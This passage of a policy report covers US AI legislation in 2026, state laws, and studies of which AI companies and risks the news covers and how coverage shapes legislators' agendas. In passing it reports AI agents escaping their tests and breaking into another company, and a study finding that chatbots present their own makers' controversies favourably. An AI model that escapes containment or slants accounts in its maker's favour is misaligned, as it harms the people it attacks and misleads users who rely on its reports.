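Dario Amodei of Anthropic published his own proposals for a law on 30 November. He had been making a general case for faster legislation since at least June, when Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compared Congress to Tolkien's Treebeard, a wise tree that takes a full day to say hello. The November essay was much more specific. It set out five rules:

- Developers would assess risks before they train a model or use it internally, as well as before they release it.
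- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models, and the government could block unsafe ones.
- Independent evaluators inside each company would have the same kind of access as employees.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help develop its successors.
- If a model's abilities passed certain limits without matching improvements in safety, the government could stop its training or deployment.

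The third rule closely resembles what Marius Hobbhahn asked senators to require on 30 September. His testimony was not the source, because Anthropic had already committed to accepting such evaluators on 12 September. Researchers, companies and legislators were sharing the same ideas that autumn, including at the hearing.

The proposal would place some burden on Anthropic. The company had already postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, and planned to test a 14-day wait before using a new model for research, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The legal minimum Amodei wants is at least four times as long. But a company that is already slowing down also gains if the law makes its rivals do the same. Amodei described six weeks as a large delay because the leading American companies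 are usually within a few months of one another, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

Amodei also took positions that most companies would resist. He wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and companies to remain liable for harm even when they follow the rules. This puts him closer to Trahan than to Cruz, since her revised bill would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It is unclear whether Amodei or Trahan influenced the other, and any conversations between them would probably have been private.

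Dario Amodei's call for Congress to regulate AI got a mixed response at best. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Greg Casar, who has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to ban superintelligent AI, replied that blog posts were nice but laws were better (*As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, Common Dreams). Altman and Greg Brockman published an essay the same day arguing for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people.

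The timing of Amodei's essay had more to do with the election than with any hearing. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) linked the essay to the Democratic majorities due to take over in January. A detailed proposal is more useful when committees are deciding what to draft.

### Where the bills stand in December

| Proposal | Main supporters | Main rule | Position in early December 2026 |
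|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte, Trahan | Safety plans, incident reports, outside audits, emergency orders | Trahan is revising it and may go ahead without Obernolte |
| Senate Commerce talks | Thune, Cruz, Klobuchar | Duty of care, government auditors | No agreed bill; Cruz hopes for agreement in the next Congress |
| Cantwell's principles | Cantwell | Federal standards, continuous testing | No bill text when she published them |
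| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley, Murphy | Liability for hacking by AI agents | Not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu, Moran | Ability to shut systems down, on federal orders in some emergencies | Not passed; Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, plans to press it next year |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders, Casar | A ban on superintelligence and a pause until a safety agency exists | Not passed |

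Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire. Its sponsors can reintroduce the same text, but earlier committee votes will not carry over. In September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote in December.

Controls on chip exports are much closer to becoming law. Legislators from both parties want to add them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass by the end of the year. The measures would track Nvidia's chips abroad and restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Amodei and OpenAI both support them. Lau and colleagues attribute the momentum largely to events involving Nvidia outside the hearings. AP reported that Huang's testimony at two hearings in early December added to the urgency, but the bills and the plan to attach them to the defence bill predated it.

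The defence bill is a well-used route for AI legislation, and the previous year's version included rules on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. A measure in the bill does not need its own floor vote, and a president who dislikes one section can stop it only by vetoing the whole bill. For someone who wants an AI law, getting it into that bill is probably more useful than a successful hearing.

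### How the states got ahead

States enacted 150 AI-related laws in 2025, up from fewer than 10 in 2020, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. California enacted 20, Texas 12 and New York 10. Congress passed 25 from 2016 to 2025.

The two counts come from different databases, and neither measures how much effect a law has. The state figure includes every enacted bill with the phrase "artificial intelligence" in its final text, so it counts bills that mention AI in passing and misses laws that instead use a term such as "automated decision system". It also includes a Montana law that limits regulation by protecting people's right to use computing power. Texas removed most duties on private companies from its AI bill before passing it, and Colorado postponed parts of its law on algorithmic discrimination until mid-2026.

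From 2017 to 2025, 113 witnesses testified at congressional hearings on general AI governance, more than on any other AI subject. Yet Congress has failed to pass a comprehensive law on it.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. In 2024 the legislature passed a stricter bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047, but Governor Newsom vetoed it. Newsom then asked for advice from a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. Wiener expanded SB 53 the next month to follow their recommendations on transparency, and Newsom signed it on 29 September.

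The law passed mainly because its author persisted, a veto showed what the governor would not accept, and an expert report helped both sides agree on a milder version. California committees held hearings on the bill, but they do so for most bills that advance, including ones that later fail. Such hearings are a step in the legislative process, so counting them as a separate cause would be odd.

SB 813, which State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in California in 2025, came from advocates, and no hearing is needed to explain it. A nonprofit called Fathom promoted its main idea, which was to have state-approved private organisations certify AI developers' safety practices. In the original version, certification would also have helped a company defend itself in court. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had described a similar market of private regulators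 in 2019. The FRONTIER Act would now send developers to "independent verification organizations", so the idea may have reached Congress through advocates too.

New York's RAISE Act passed the state legislature in June 2025, before California's SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and she said it built on California's framework. The content of the final law therefore came more from California's statute than from testimony. By September 2026 Illinois also had a frontier safety law, SB 315. Illinois most likely copied from California and New York, though there is less evidence for this.

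The June 2026 House draft copied the states as well, as a comparison with SB 53 makes plain.

| | California's SB 53 | House draft, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies with the most duties | "Large frontier developers" with annual revenue above $500 million | The same |
| Main document | A published "frontier AI framework" | The same |
| Harm that counts as catastrophic | Death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
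| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million per violation per day |
| Regular outside audits | Not required | Every six months |

The revenue threshold, number of casualties and document name all match, which is too much overlap to be a coincidence. This is the clearest case of shared text in any of these episodes, and the text came from Sacramento, not a congressional hearing.

State laws also give Congress a reason to act. Companies would rather follow one national rule than several different state ones, and some will accept federal duties to get it. The federal government has also tried to block state laws directly. In 2025 the Senate struck a proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill, but that December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP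 she thought a federal deal was more likely than a year before, partly because of state laws.

### Do hearings replace laws or prepare for them?

One reading of the federal record is that hearings substitute for legislation. A senator who questions a chief executive gets a video clip and the appearance of action without voting for a rule that a donor or a president might dislike. Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, said "there's a perception that we haven't done anything" three years after his party's AI working group began, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. In the September AP story that ABC News carried, Warner said that Congress never does anything "until we have a holy heck moment".

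Congress has held hearings and failed to legislate, but the hearings were probably not a substitute for legislation. Senators seem unlikely to have passed more laws if they had held fewer hearings. The Commerce talks stalled because the parties could not agree on a bill, and Trump might have vetoed it. Cancelling the "Rogue AI" hearing would not have removed either obstacle. It is more plausible that hearings make inaction less embarrassing, and so may weaken the pressure to overcome such obstacles.

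The other reading is that hearings build the knowledge and alliances that later laws need. The best evidence is the work of Blumenthal and Hawley, who started with a series of hearings in 2023 and have since written a framework, a testing bill and the GUARD Act together, despite disagreeing about most other subjects. Hawley will be in the minority in January, but Blumenthal will be in the majority and already knows what they agree on.

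Private meetings can have the same effect. Young was one of the four hosts of the Insight Forums in 2023, and Cantwell said the forums helped her committee. In 2024 the two co-sponsored a bill with Hickenlooper to write the federal AI testing centre into law, and they tried again in 2026. Their alliance has kept the effort going, but Congress has not passed such a law.

If hearings help people find allies, they help opponents of regulation as well as supporters. In spring 2025 a witness from the R Street Institute asked House committees to pause or override state AI laws, and in May the House voted for the ten-year ban that the Senate later removed.

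Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a House seat in November and will bring to Congress what he learned about which provisions a governor would veto and which the companies could accept. He wants federal safety requirements, independent checks and whistleblower protections. The new House AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which has more than two dozen members from both parties, plans to investigate incidents as they happen and help write bills. Wiener and the caucus can do this work without hearings, but a hearing is still the easiest way to get other members to listen.

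## Which AI companies and risks the news concentrates on

The hearings of autumn 2026 dealt mostly with OpenAI and with agents that broke out of their tests. If news coverage had been equally narrow, it might have helped steer legislators toward those subjects. Few of the people who complain that the press is obsessed with one company or one risk have counted the coverage. Existing counts show that it clusters heavily on a few companies but was spread more widely across risks, at least up to late 2024.

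### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of concentration is the share of stories about the one, two or four most-covered subjects. It does not show how the remaining stories are distributed.

Economists use the Herfindahl index to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. Applied to news, the index is the sum of the squares of every subject's share of coverage, with each share written as a decimal. It is 1 if every story is about the same subject, and it falls as coverage evens out. Dividing 1 by the index gives the effective number of topics, which is how many equally covered subjects would produce the same index.

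Suppose a group of newspapers publishes 100 stories about five AI risks in one week. Then some AI agents break into a company, and the same newspapers publish 300 such stories the next week.

| Risk | Stories, week 1 | Share | Stories, week 2 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue agents | 30 | 30% | 210 | 70% |
| Job losses | 25 | 25% | 30 | 10% |
| Deepfakes | 20 | 20% | 30 | 10% |
| Discrimination | 15 | 15% | 15 | 5% |
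| Energy use | 10 | 10% | 15 | 5% |

In week 1 the index is 0.30² + 0.25² + 0.20² + 0.15² + 0.10² = 0.225, or about 4.4 effective topics. In week 2 it is 0.70² + 0.10² + 0.10² + 0.05² + 0.05² = 0.515, or about 1.9 effective topics. The combined share of the top two risks rises from 55% to 80%.

Four of the five shares have fallen by at least half, but no risk has fewer stories than before, and three of those four have more. Someone who cares about energy use has more to read than before. A rise in concentration alone is therefore not evidence that coverage of some risks is crowding out coverage of others. Shares matter more where space is fixed, as on a front page or in a half-hour news bulletin.

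### The companies in the news

*Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) provides a rough count of coverage by company. To gather news stories for testing whether chatbots play down their makers' scandals, Finke and Casper collected *New York Times* articles and popular links from Hacker News, a site where programmers share and vote on links, from April 2024 to April 2026. An AI model then identified the company each item was mainly about and scored how politically controversial the item was, on a scale up to 10.

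| Company | Items | Share of these items | Average controversy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 775 | 30% | 3.9 |
| Google | 755 | 29% | 3.6 |
| Meta | 419 | 16% | 5.1 |
| Anthropic | 405 | 16% | 2.8 |
| xAI | 99 | 4% | 6.8 |
| DeepSeek | 99 | 4% | 3.5 |
| Mistral | 28 | 1% | 0.9 |
| Alibaba | 25 | 1% | 2.0 |

Four American companies account for 90% of the items. The Herfindahl index is about 0.23, so coverage of these eight companies is about as concentrated as if it were split equally among 4.4 companies.

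These figures come from one newspaper and a site for programmers, which are not a cross-section of the news. The collection could include *Times* articles tagged "Google" or "Meta" but not AI, so some may be about online advertising or Instagram. That would inflate the totals for Google and Meta compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, which do little besides AI. Finke and Casper also left out Microsoft, because too few of its models were available on the platform they used, and never considered Nvidia, which is often in the news but is mainly a chipmaker.

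xAI's stories had the highest average controversy score, but OpenAI had nearly eight times as many, which suggests that scandal alone doesn't determine how much coverage a company gets. Chinese developers received little critical attention. When Finke and Casper searched automatically for damaging stories about each company, they found only ten about DeepSeek and two about Alibaba that suited their experiment, and had to add more by hand.

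OpenAI's prominence dates from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that at most of the outlets it examined, between 50% and 75% of AI articles published after the launch mentioned ChatGPT. Some outlets had hardly covered AI before. Only about 1% of the Fox News articles in the collection came from the first six months it covered, which were before the launch. For much of the public, news about AI began as news about one company's product. But counting mentions overstates OpenAI's share of attention, because an article about something else can mention ChatGPT as a familiar example.

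### The risks in the news

Most articles about AI do not mention any harm. *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024) found that 19.1% of 91,930 articles mentioned a negative effect. A later study by the same team found 38%, so the share depends heavily on which articles researchers collect and how they look for harm.

That later study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), searched GDELT, a database of online news, for English-language articles from January 2022 to October 2024 that contained any of 41 AI-related keywords. The search returned 1.2 million articles. The study kept those from national news outlets that had a rating for political leaning, but paywalls and dead links blocked most of these, leaving 42,853 articles from 27 countries. OpenAI's GPT-4o identified the articles that described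 effects of AI, summarised each harm in a sentence and sorted the harms into categories. It found harms in 16,312 articles.

| Risk category | Share of the 16,312 articles | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | 50.6% | Job losses, financial instability, deception, election interference |
| Legal and rights-related | 32.9% | Loss of privacy, discrimination, copyright infringement |
| Cognitive | 14.2% | Emotional harm, over-reliance on AI, loss of creativity |
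| Content safety | 8.3% | Child abuse material, hate speech, help with making weapons |
| Existential | 7.2% | Loss of control over AI, human extinction |
| Environmental | 1.9% | Use of energy and water, damage from mining |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one article can report several kinds of harm. Over this period, about seven times as many articles raised societal risks as existential ones.

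Even 7.2% may be slightly too high. Two of the researchers labelled 1,060 harms by hand to check GPT-4o's labels. The model identified 95% of the harms they considered existential, but a quarter of the harms it labelled existential belonged in other categories. Its instructions may partly explain this. As printed in the paper, they define existential threats as inequalities in access to AI, which looks like an accidental copy of the definition of ethical risks.

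A bigger problem is that the ranking includes only six of the study's 12 categories, the ones on which GPT-4o was accurate enough. One of the missing categories, system and operational risks, covers security flaws, malfunctions and unsafe autonomous operation, and was the third-largest in the hand-labelled sample, with 129 of the 1,060 harms. A story about an agent breaking into another company's computers could easily belong in that category, so the ranking is least informative about the kind of risk that dominated the 2026 hearings.

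The same two categories ranked highest in every region, but the others varied. Content safety came up in 15.6% of articles in the Middle East, almost twice the global figure, and existential risk was most common in Europe and the Middle East, at 9.0%. Outlets with a strong political leaning, left or right, generally reported more harms than centrist ones. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk more often than left-leaning ones (9.1% against 6.8%) and environmental harm less often (0.7% against 2.4%).

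### The same news, sorted differently

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) compared news coverage in six countries using seven risk categories from a catalogue compiled at MIT. GPT-4o's labels matched the human labels much more often this time. The table shows the percentage of each country's harm-reporting articles that mentioned each risk.

| Risk category | US | UK | India | Australia | Israel | South Africa |
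|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 37 | 37 | 29 | 35 | 25 | 45 |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 31 | 38 | 35 | 39 | 35 | 33 |
| Discrimination and toxic content | 20 | 21 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 24 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 20 | 19 | 15 | 14 | 21 | 18 |
| Misinformation | 20 | 18 | 16 | 22 | 15 | 19 |
| Privacy and security | 14 | 15 | 16 | 17 | 19 | 15 |
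| Human-computer interaction, such as over-reliance | 9 | 11 | 8 | 9 | 6 | 8 |

Socioeconomic and environmental harm came first in the United States and South Africa, while misuse came first in the other four countries. The differences between countries were statistically significant for every category except privacy and security. Allaham and colleagues suggest that history, such as South Africa's debates about discrimination since apartheid, could explain some of the differences.

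Another explanation is that some of the samples are small. South Africa contributed 206 articles, 148 of them from the *Daily Maverick*, and Israel contributed 266, 190 of them from the *Jerusalem Post*. For these two countries, the table may mostly reflect the priorities of a single newsroom in each. The American figures are more reliable because they draw on nearly 8,000 articles from 69 outlets.

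In the United States, outlets on the right covered socioeconomic and environmental harm much less than others did. It appeared in 25.7% of their articles about harms, compared with 36.7% on the left and 40.2% at centre-right outlets such as *Forbes* and *Fortune*. Outlets on the right covered misuse (43.1% vs. 36.2%) and discrimination (36.1% vs. 24.9%) more than those on the left.

Right-leaning and left-leaning outlets could raise opposite complaints within the same category. Under discrimination, right-leaning outlets objected that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, while left-leaning outlets reported on mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour. Under system safety, right-leaning outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity, while left-leaning outlets wrote about chatbots whose safeguards were easy to break. Legislators who read opposite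 sides' coverage could both conclude that "AI bias" was a serious problem but want completely different laws.

However, the right-leaning group has only about 460 articles, and 430 of them came from five sites, including Hot Air and NewsBusters, which mainly publish commentary. The results are weak evidence of what most conservative Americans read or watch, especially because the study did not cover television.

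The two 2025 studies seem to use many of the same articles, so they do not confirm each other independently. In the 27-country study, the totals for these six countries add up to 31,252 articles, the same number the six-country study started with.

Because of this overlap, comparing the two studies shows how much the choice of categories matters. If each mention of a category counts as one item, the six-country study has about 6.0 effective topics out of seven, so coverage looks close to even. The same calculation gives about 3.3 out of six for the 27-country study, so coverage looks fairly concentrated. The additional countries can explain only part of the difference, since nearly three quarters of the articles came from the same six. Much of the difference comes from the broad "societal" category, which combines job losses, fraud, election interference and threats to journalism. Showing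 that coverage has narrowed to one risk therefore requires stating which other risks were counted and using the same categories before and after.

### Why coverage clusters

Journalists tend to favour events that are new, surprising and easy to illustrate, such as a chatbot encouraging a teenager to harm himself. Electricity use rises gradually, so there is seldom a particular event to report, which probably helps explain why environmental harm appeared in so few articles. Allaham and colleagues suggest that shared ideas about what is newsworthy and the technology industry's influence on reporting could explain why coverage was so similar across regions, though they did not test either explanation.

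Companies make some stories easy to write. A model launch comes with a date, a demonstration, benchmark scores and often an executive to interview, so a reporter can publish within hours. Investigating how a welfare office uses software to detect fraud might take months. The effect on coverage varies with the kind of outlet. *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian News* (2024) sorted articles into 19 topics by the words they had in common, and found that technology publications drove product coverage. AI in elections, the most prominent local issue, was the third-biggest topic for general news outlets but barely appeared in the two technology publications.

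Famous executives also attract coverage. One of the 19 Brazilian topics consisted of articles about OpenAI's board dismissing and then reinstating Sam Altman in November 2023, many of which retold the whole sequence of events. The episode had little direct effect on Brazil, but unlike most regulatory questions, it was a conflict involving a well-known person, with new developments almost every day.

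Reporters can also only cover what they find out. The Medicare breach stayed out of the news for about three months, mostly because the Australian government did not know about it, whereas Hugging Face announced its own breach within days. News about incidents therefore concentrates on companies when they or their victims disclose what happened. A developer that searches thoroughly for failures and reports them could get worse coverage than one that never checks, which is one argument for making every company report to the same standard.

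Some journalists use AI models for research and writing, which may be starting to add another bias to the news. Finke and Casper found that models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed their own makers' controversies more favourably than expected, given how they discussed other companies' controversies. The effect was about four times as large for xAI as for OpenAI, and there was no sign of it for Google, Meta or Alibaba. Finke and Casper recommend that journalists use models from more than one company, or none, for politically sensitive work. They did not examine whether this bias had changed any published articles.

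Finally, *When it Rains, it Pours* (2023) describes two ways in which news coverage of a subject leads to more coverage. Within a newsroom, a subject that has already received a lot of coverage seems more newsworthy, so the next story about it needs less justification. Editors also see a story doing well at other news organisations and assign their own reporters to it. A company or risk that starts with slightly more coverage can therefore quickly gain much more, even if the risk has not become more serious.

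### Media storms

News coverage is most concentrated during a media storm, a sudden, large and lasting surge in coverage of one event or issue. In *The Non-Linear Effect of Information on Political Attention*, Walgrave, Boydstun and colleagues (2017) found that news coverage is more strongly linked to congressional hearings during storms than at other times.

Researchers set numerical thresholds so that not every busy news day counts. One recent test requires coverage to rise by at least 150% from the previous week, reach at least 100 articles a week across five leading American newspapers, and stay high for at least a week. In the invented example, stories about rogue agents rise by 600%, from 30 to 210, which would qualify if coverage stayed high for at least a week.

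Earlier work by the same group found that the *New York Times* and a Belgian newspaper divided their attention among issues more unevenly during media storms than in ordinary coverage. Storms in the *Times* lasted 16 days on average. They last partly because some reporters stay after the initial rush to investigate what lies behind the event, which produces new stories after the original one has gone stale. Coverage of the Hugging Face breach seems to have followed this pattern, with reports of the attack followed weeks later by reports on how much OpenAI had let outside investigators see.

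Similar events can get very different treatment. In 2023 the loss of the *Titan* submersible, which killed five people, set off a media storm, but the sinking of a migrant boat off Greece a few days earlier, which killed hundreds, did not. A 2026 book by Amber Boydstun and three co-authors, which UC Davis summarises, tries to explain such differences. They matched 43 storms with comparable events that never became storms, and concluded that a storm needs three ingredients:

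- "heat", meaning that the event itself is dramatic and there is good evidence of it, such as video;
- "fuel", meaning that it connects with something people already know or argue about;
- "oxygen", meaning that no bigger story is taking up the space, and that politicians, celebrities or social media spread it further.

All three ingredients were strong in every storm the researchers examined, and at least one was weak in every event that failed to become a storm. This perfect fit is suspicious because the researchers rated the ingredients themselves, knowing which events had become storms, and they acknowledge that the ratings are subjective. "Oxygen" is also partly a consequence of coverage, since politicians talk about what is in the news. The model is useful for describing a storm afterwards, but these results don't show that it can predict one.

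The Hugging Face breach appears to have had all three. The idea of AI agents escaping and attacking another company was dramatic, people were already arguing about AI safety, and members of Congress were proposing bills within a week of the first announcement. But we can't tell from these studies whether it was a media storm, or how far it shifted coverage towards OpenAI and rogue agents. The two on risks stop in October 2024, and Finke and Casper's count of companies stops in April 2026, three months before the breach.

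Answering the question would take a weekly count of stories about each company and each risk, in the same outlets, from at least June to December 2026. The count might well show several surges in coverage instead of one, since new disclosures came in July, late August and late September. It would need to include the number of stories as well as each company's and risk's share of the total, to show whether risks such as job losses or discrimination had actually lost coverage.

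## Whether coverage changes which risks policymakers take up

Heavy coverage of rogue AI agents could easily get senators talking about them. Getting a committee to hold a hearing on them would be harder, and getting it to drop a hearing on job losses to make room would be harder still. No published study appears to have tested whether AI coverage has either of the last two effects. The best evidence comes from experiments on what people discuss, research on older issues, and a few AI hearings whose background is well documented.

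### How news affects public discussion

News outlets choose stories that interest their audience, so coverage and public discussion can match even if neither influences the other. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, avoided this problem by persuading outlets to publish in randomly chosen weeks. They recruited 48 outlets, mostly small, and 33 took part in the main experiment. In each trial, two to five outlets wrote about the same subject within a broad policy area such as immigration, climate or jobs. The researchers picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, chose one at random for publication, and counted Twitter posts about the policy area in both. They ran 35 trials between October 2014 and March 2016.

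On the first day, the articles increased posts about the policy area by 19.4%. Over the week they added about 13,000 posts, equal to 62.7% of an average day's total or 10.4% of a week's. The effect was close to zero by the sixth day. Supporters of both parties responded about equally, and the balance of opinion in the posts shifted by 2.3 percentage points towards the view the articles took.

Because the researchers chose the week at random, this is unusually good evidence that news changes what people talk about. Bigger outlets probably have more effect. In an informal check, the researchers found that discussion of water quality more than tripled for a day after a *New York Times* story about fracking and drinking water. But AI was not one of their eleven policy areas, they avoided weeks when they expected a lot of other news, and the discussion they measured was on Twitter, where posting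 takes almost no effort.

People can also talk about a subject more without changing their minds about it. *Experimental Evidence on the (Limited) Influence of Reputable Media Outlets* (Anand, King and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments with Focus Online, a large German news site, and about 15,000 participants. The experiments randomly varied whether people saw true or false stories about crime, the economy, the environment or gender equality. The stories had a large effect on people's factual beliefs but almost none on their political attitudes or the policies they wanted, at least in the short term. If AI news works the same way, millions of voters could learn about the Hugging Face breach from the news without becoming more supportive of licensing AI developers.

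### Whether legislators follow the news

Researchers can also use legislators' social media posts to see who takes up an issue first. Barberá, Casas and colleagues (2019), in *Who Leads?*, took 651,116 tweets that members of Congress posted in 2013 and 2014, sorted them into topics, and kept 46 political issues, from gun violence to Ebola. They did the same with tweets from 36 large news outlets and from samples of the general public, people who followed the news, and each party's supporters. They then used daily figures to estimate how a rise in one group's attention predicted the others' attention over the next 15 days.

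Members of Congress followed the public's attention to issues more than they led it, and the difference was largest for Republican supporters. When these supporters' attention to an issue rose by 10 percentage points for one day, members of both parties gave it about 3 points more attention in total over the following 15 days. The same rise among members of Congress predicted an increase of only about 1 point among Republican supporters. Members also followed their own party's supporters much more closely than they followed the general public.

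The news outlets often took up issues before Congress did, and they tended to cover what partisans cared about. This suggests that coverage may reach legislators partly through their most committed voters. If so, the two parties could take up different AI risks, since left-leaning and right-leaning outlets emphasise different ones. But Barberá and colleagues call their results descriptive rather than causal. An outside event could have drawn every group's attention, with some reacting faster than others. Tweeting about an issue also takes a member of Congress far less effort than holding a hearing on it.

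That difference in effort helps explain why earlier research was inconsistent. *The Contingency of the Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power* (Walgrave and Van Aelst, 2006) compared 19 studies of the media's influence on politicians. Almost half found a strong effect, four a considerable one, three a weak one and four hardly any. All the studies that found a strong effect measured symbolic responses, such as a president's speeches. Studies that measured laws or spending found much weaker effects.

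Walgrave and Van Aelst argue that a voter can start caring about a new issue without giving anything up, while a politician has to move staff, time and money away from something else. Politicians respond to coverage mostly because they think it shapes or reflects what voters want, and a quick public gesture is often enough to show that they care. The review counts hearings and debates among the more symbolic responses, which fits the expectation that hearings follow the news more closely than laws do.

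The review also lists conditions that make the media more influential. The table applies several of them to AI in the United States.

| Influence is stronger when | Does this hold for AI? |
|---|---|
| People can't observe the problem without the news | Mostly. Few people outside a company can see what its unreleased models do |
| The issue is new and politicians have no settled position | It did in 2023, but less so by 2026 |
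| Coverage is negative and points to a clear solution | Coverage of incidents is negative, but people disagree about solutions |
| One body is clearly responsible | No. Several committees and agencies share the subject |
| Outlets cover the same thing in the same way for some time | Sometimes, after a major incident |
| There is no election campaign | No in autumn 2026, when the parties were promoting their own issues |

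AI meets only some of these conditions, so they don't give a clear prediction. Walgrave and Van Aelst also call them a preliminary theory. More than thirty further studies appeared between 2005 and 2015, according to *Mass Media Effects and the Political Agenda*, but they all predate ChatGPT.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The best-known argument about attention to AI risks is about existential risk, the danger that AI could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people. Public interest in this risk rose quickly in spring 2023. That March, an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models. In May, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war.

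Critics replied that this talk would draw attention away from harms people were already suffering, such as biased software, deepfake pornography and lost jobs. An editorial in *Nature* that June urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as quoted in the reply *Big bang, low bar*. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against bias in AI, said that treating hypothetical harms as more important "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention".

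Critics argue that attention to extinction risk draws attention away from AI's other harms. This is plausible, because attention and money are limited and people take cues from one another about what to worry about. Companies might also prefer a debate about future systems to one about the products they sell now. But concern about extinction could instead draw attention away from subjects unrelated to AI, or lead people to notice AI's other harms, and which effect is larger is an empirical question.

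Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim on the public. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them from Britain and the rest from the United States. Some participants read five headlines and short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in style.

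Participants then rated different outcomes. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed average ratings compared with the control group. An asterisk marks results that stayed statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

| What people rated | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000) | Study 3 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
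| AI's capability to cause present harms, 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of present harms, 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harms if they occur, 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The headlines made extinction seem more plausible but did not consistently reduce concern about anything else. In Study 1, they raised concern about present harms. In every group in Study 3, people thought AI was more capable of causing present harms, and more likely to cause them, than existential ones.

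The main evidence for distraction is the fall of 0.42 points in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after the correction and was not reproduced in the larger Study 3. The fall may have been due to chance, since Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies. They also measured reactions to a handful of headlines in a single sitting, so months of coverage could have a different effect. Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones, in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*.

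Around the end of 2023, an AI governance worker posted a check of several other indicators on an online forum. Google searches for most of the researchers and organisations that focus on present harms had held steady or risen since the spring, and those researchers were gaining Twitter followers at least as fast as before. A statistical model of the search data mostly found no effect of interest in existential risk on searches about present harms that was distinguishable from zero. The clearest exception was copyright, where searches fell somewhat as interest in existential risk rose. But the model assumed that no hidden factor was driving both kinds of search, which the analyst admitted was unrealistic.

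Funding also continued. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, more than twice its largest previous grant to the group. Grants can take many months to arrange, though, so this one may reflect priorities from before the debate. President Biden's executive order on AI that October also covered both kinds of risk, including bias, fraud, privacy and job losses.

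The AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023 gives the critics more support. Three of its four roundtables on risk covered subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness together. The organisers said they were not minimising other harms but thought existing international processes could handle them better. That is a fair reason for one summit's focus, but it would be less convincing if every later summit had the same focus.

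Together, these indicators make it unlikely that attention to present harms fell sharply right away. But they cover only the first few months, and the analyst, who said he worked closer to the existential-risk side of the debate, called each one weak on its own.

### Why committees have less room than voters

Public concern can rise for every AI risk at once, since a survey respondent can rate extinction, discrimination and job losses all at 10 out of 10. Committees have to choose among risks because their time for hearings is limited. Each hearing needs a free date, a room, staff to prepare it and several hours from members who also sit on other panels. If a subcommittee has time for two AI hearings this year and holds both on rogue agents, it has no time for one on discrimination.

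Hoes and Gilardi therefore leave open the part of the distraction claim that matters most to legislators. Asking people to rank risks would come closer to a committee's choice, because moving one risk up pushes another down. The first two studies included rankings, but the published article focuses on the separate ratings. An even closer test would randomly vary which news legislative staff read, then have them divide a fixed number of hearing days among risks.

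The limit on hearings is also less rigid than in the example. One session can cover several risks, as the Senate's hearing with Sam Altman did in May 2023. Committees have separate calendars, so a Senate Banking Committee hearing on chip exports does not leave the House Education and Workforce Committee with fewer days for its own hearings.

In 2023, when the distraction argument became popular, the number of witnesses at congressional AI hearings rose from 18 to 131, according to Stanford HAI. Even if all 18 witnesses in 2022 had discussed present harms, the number doing so would have fallen in 2023 only if less than 14% of that year's witnesses discussed them. It is therefore unlikely that talk of extinction reduced the total that year, though present harms may still have received too little attention. Crowding out is a greater risk when the number of hearings stops growing, as it did in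 2024, when fewer witnesses testified.

### What Congress took up

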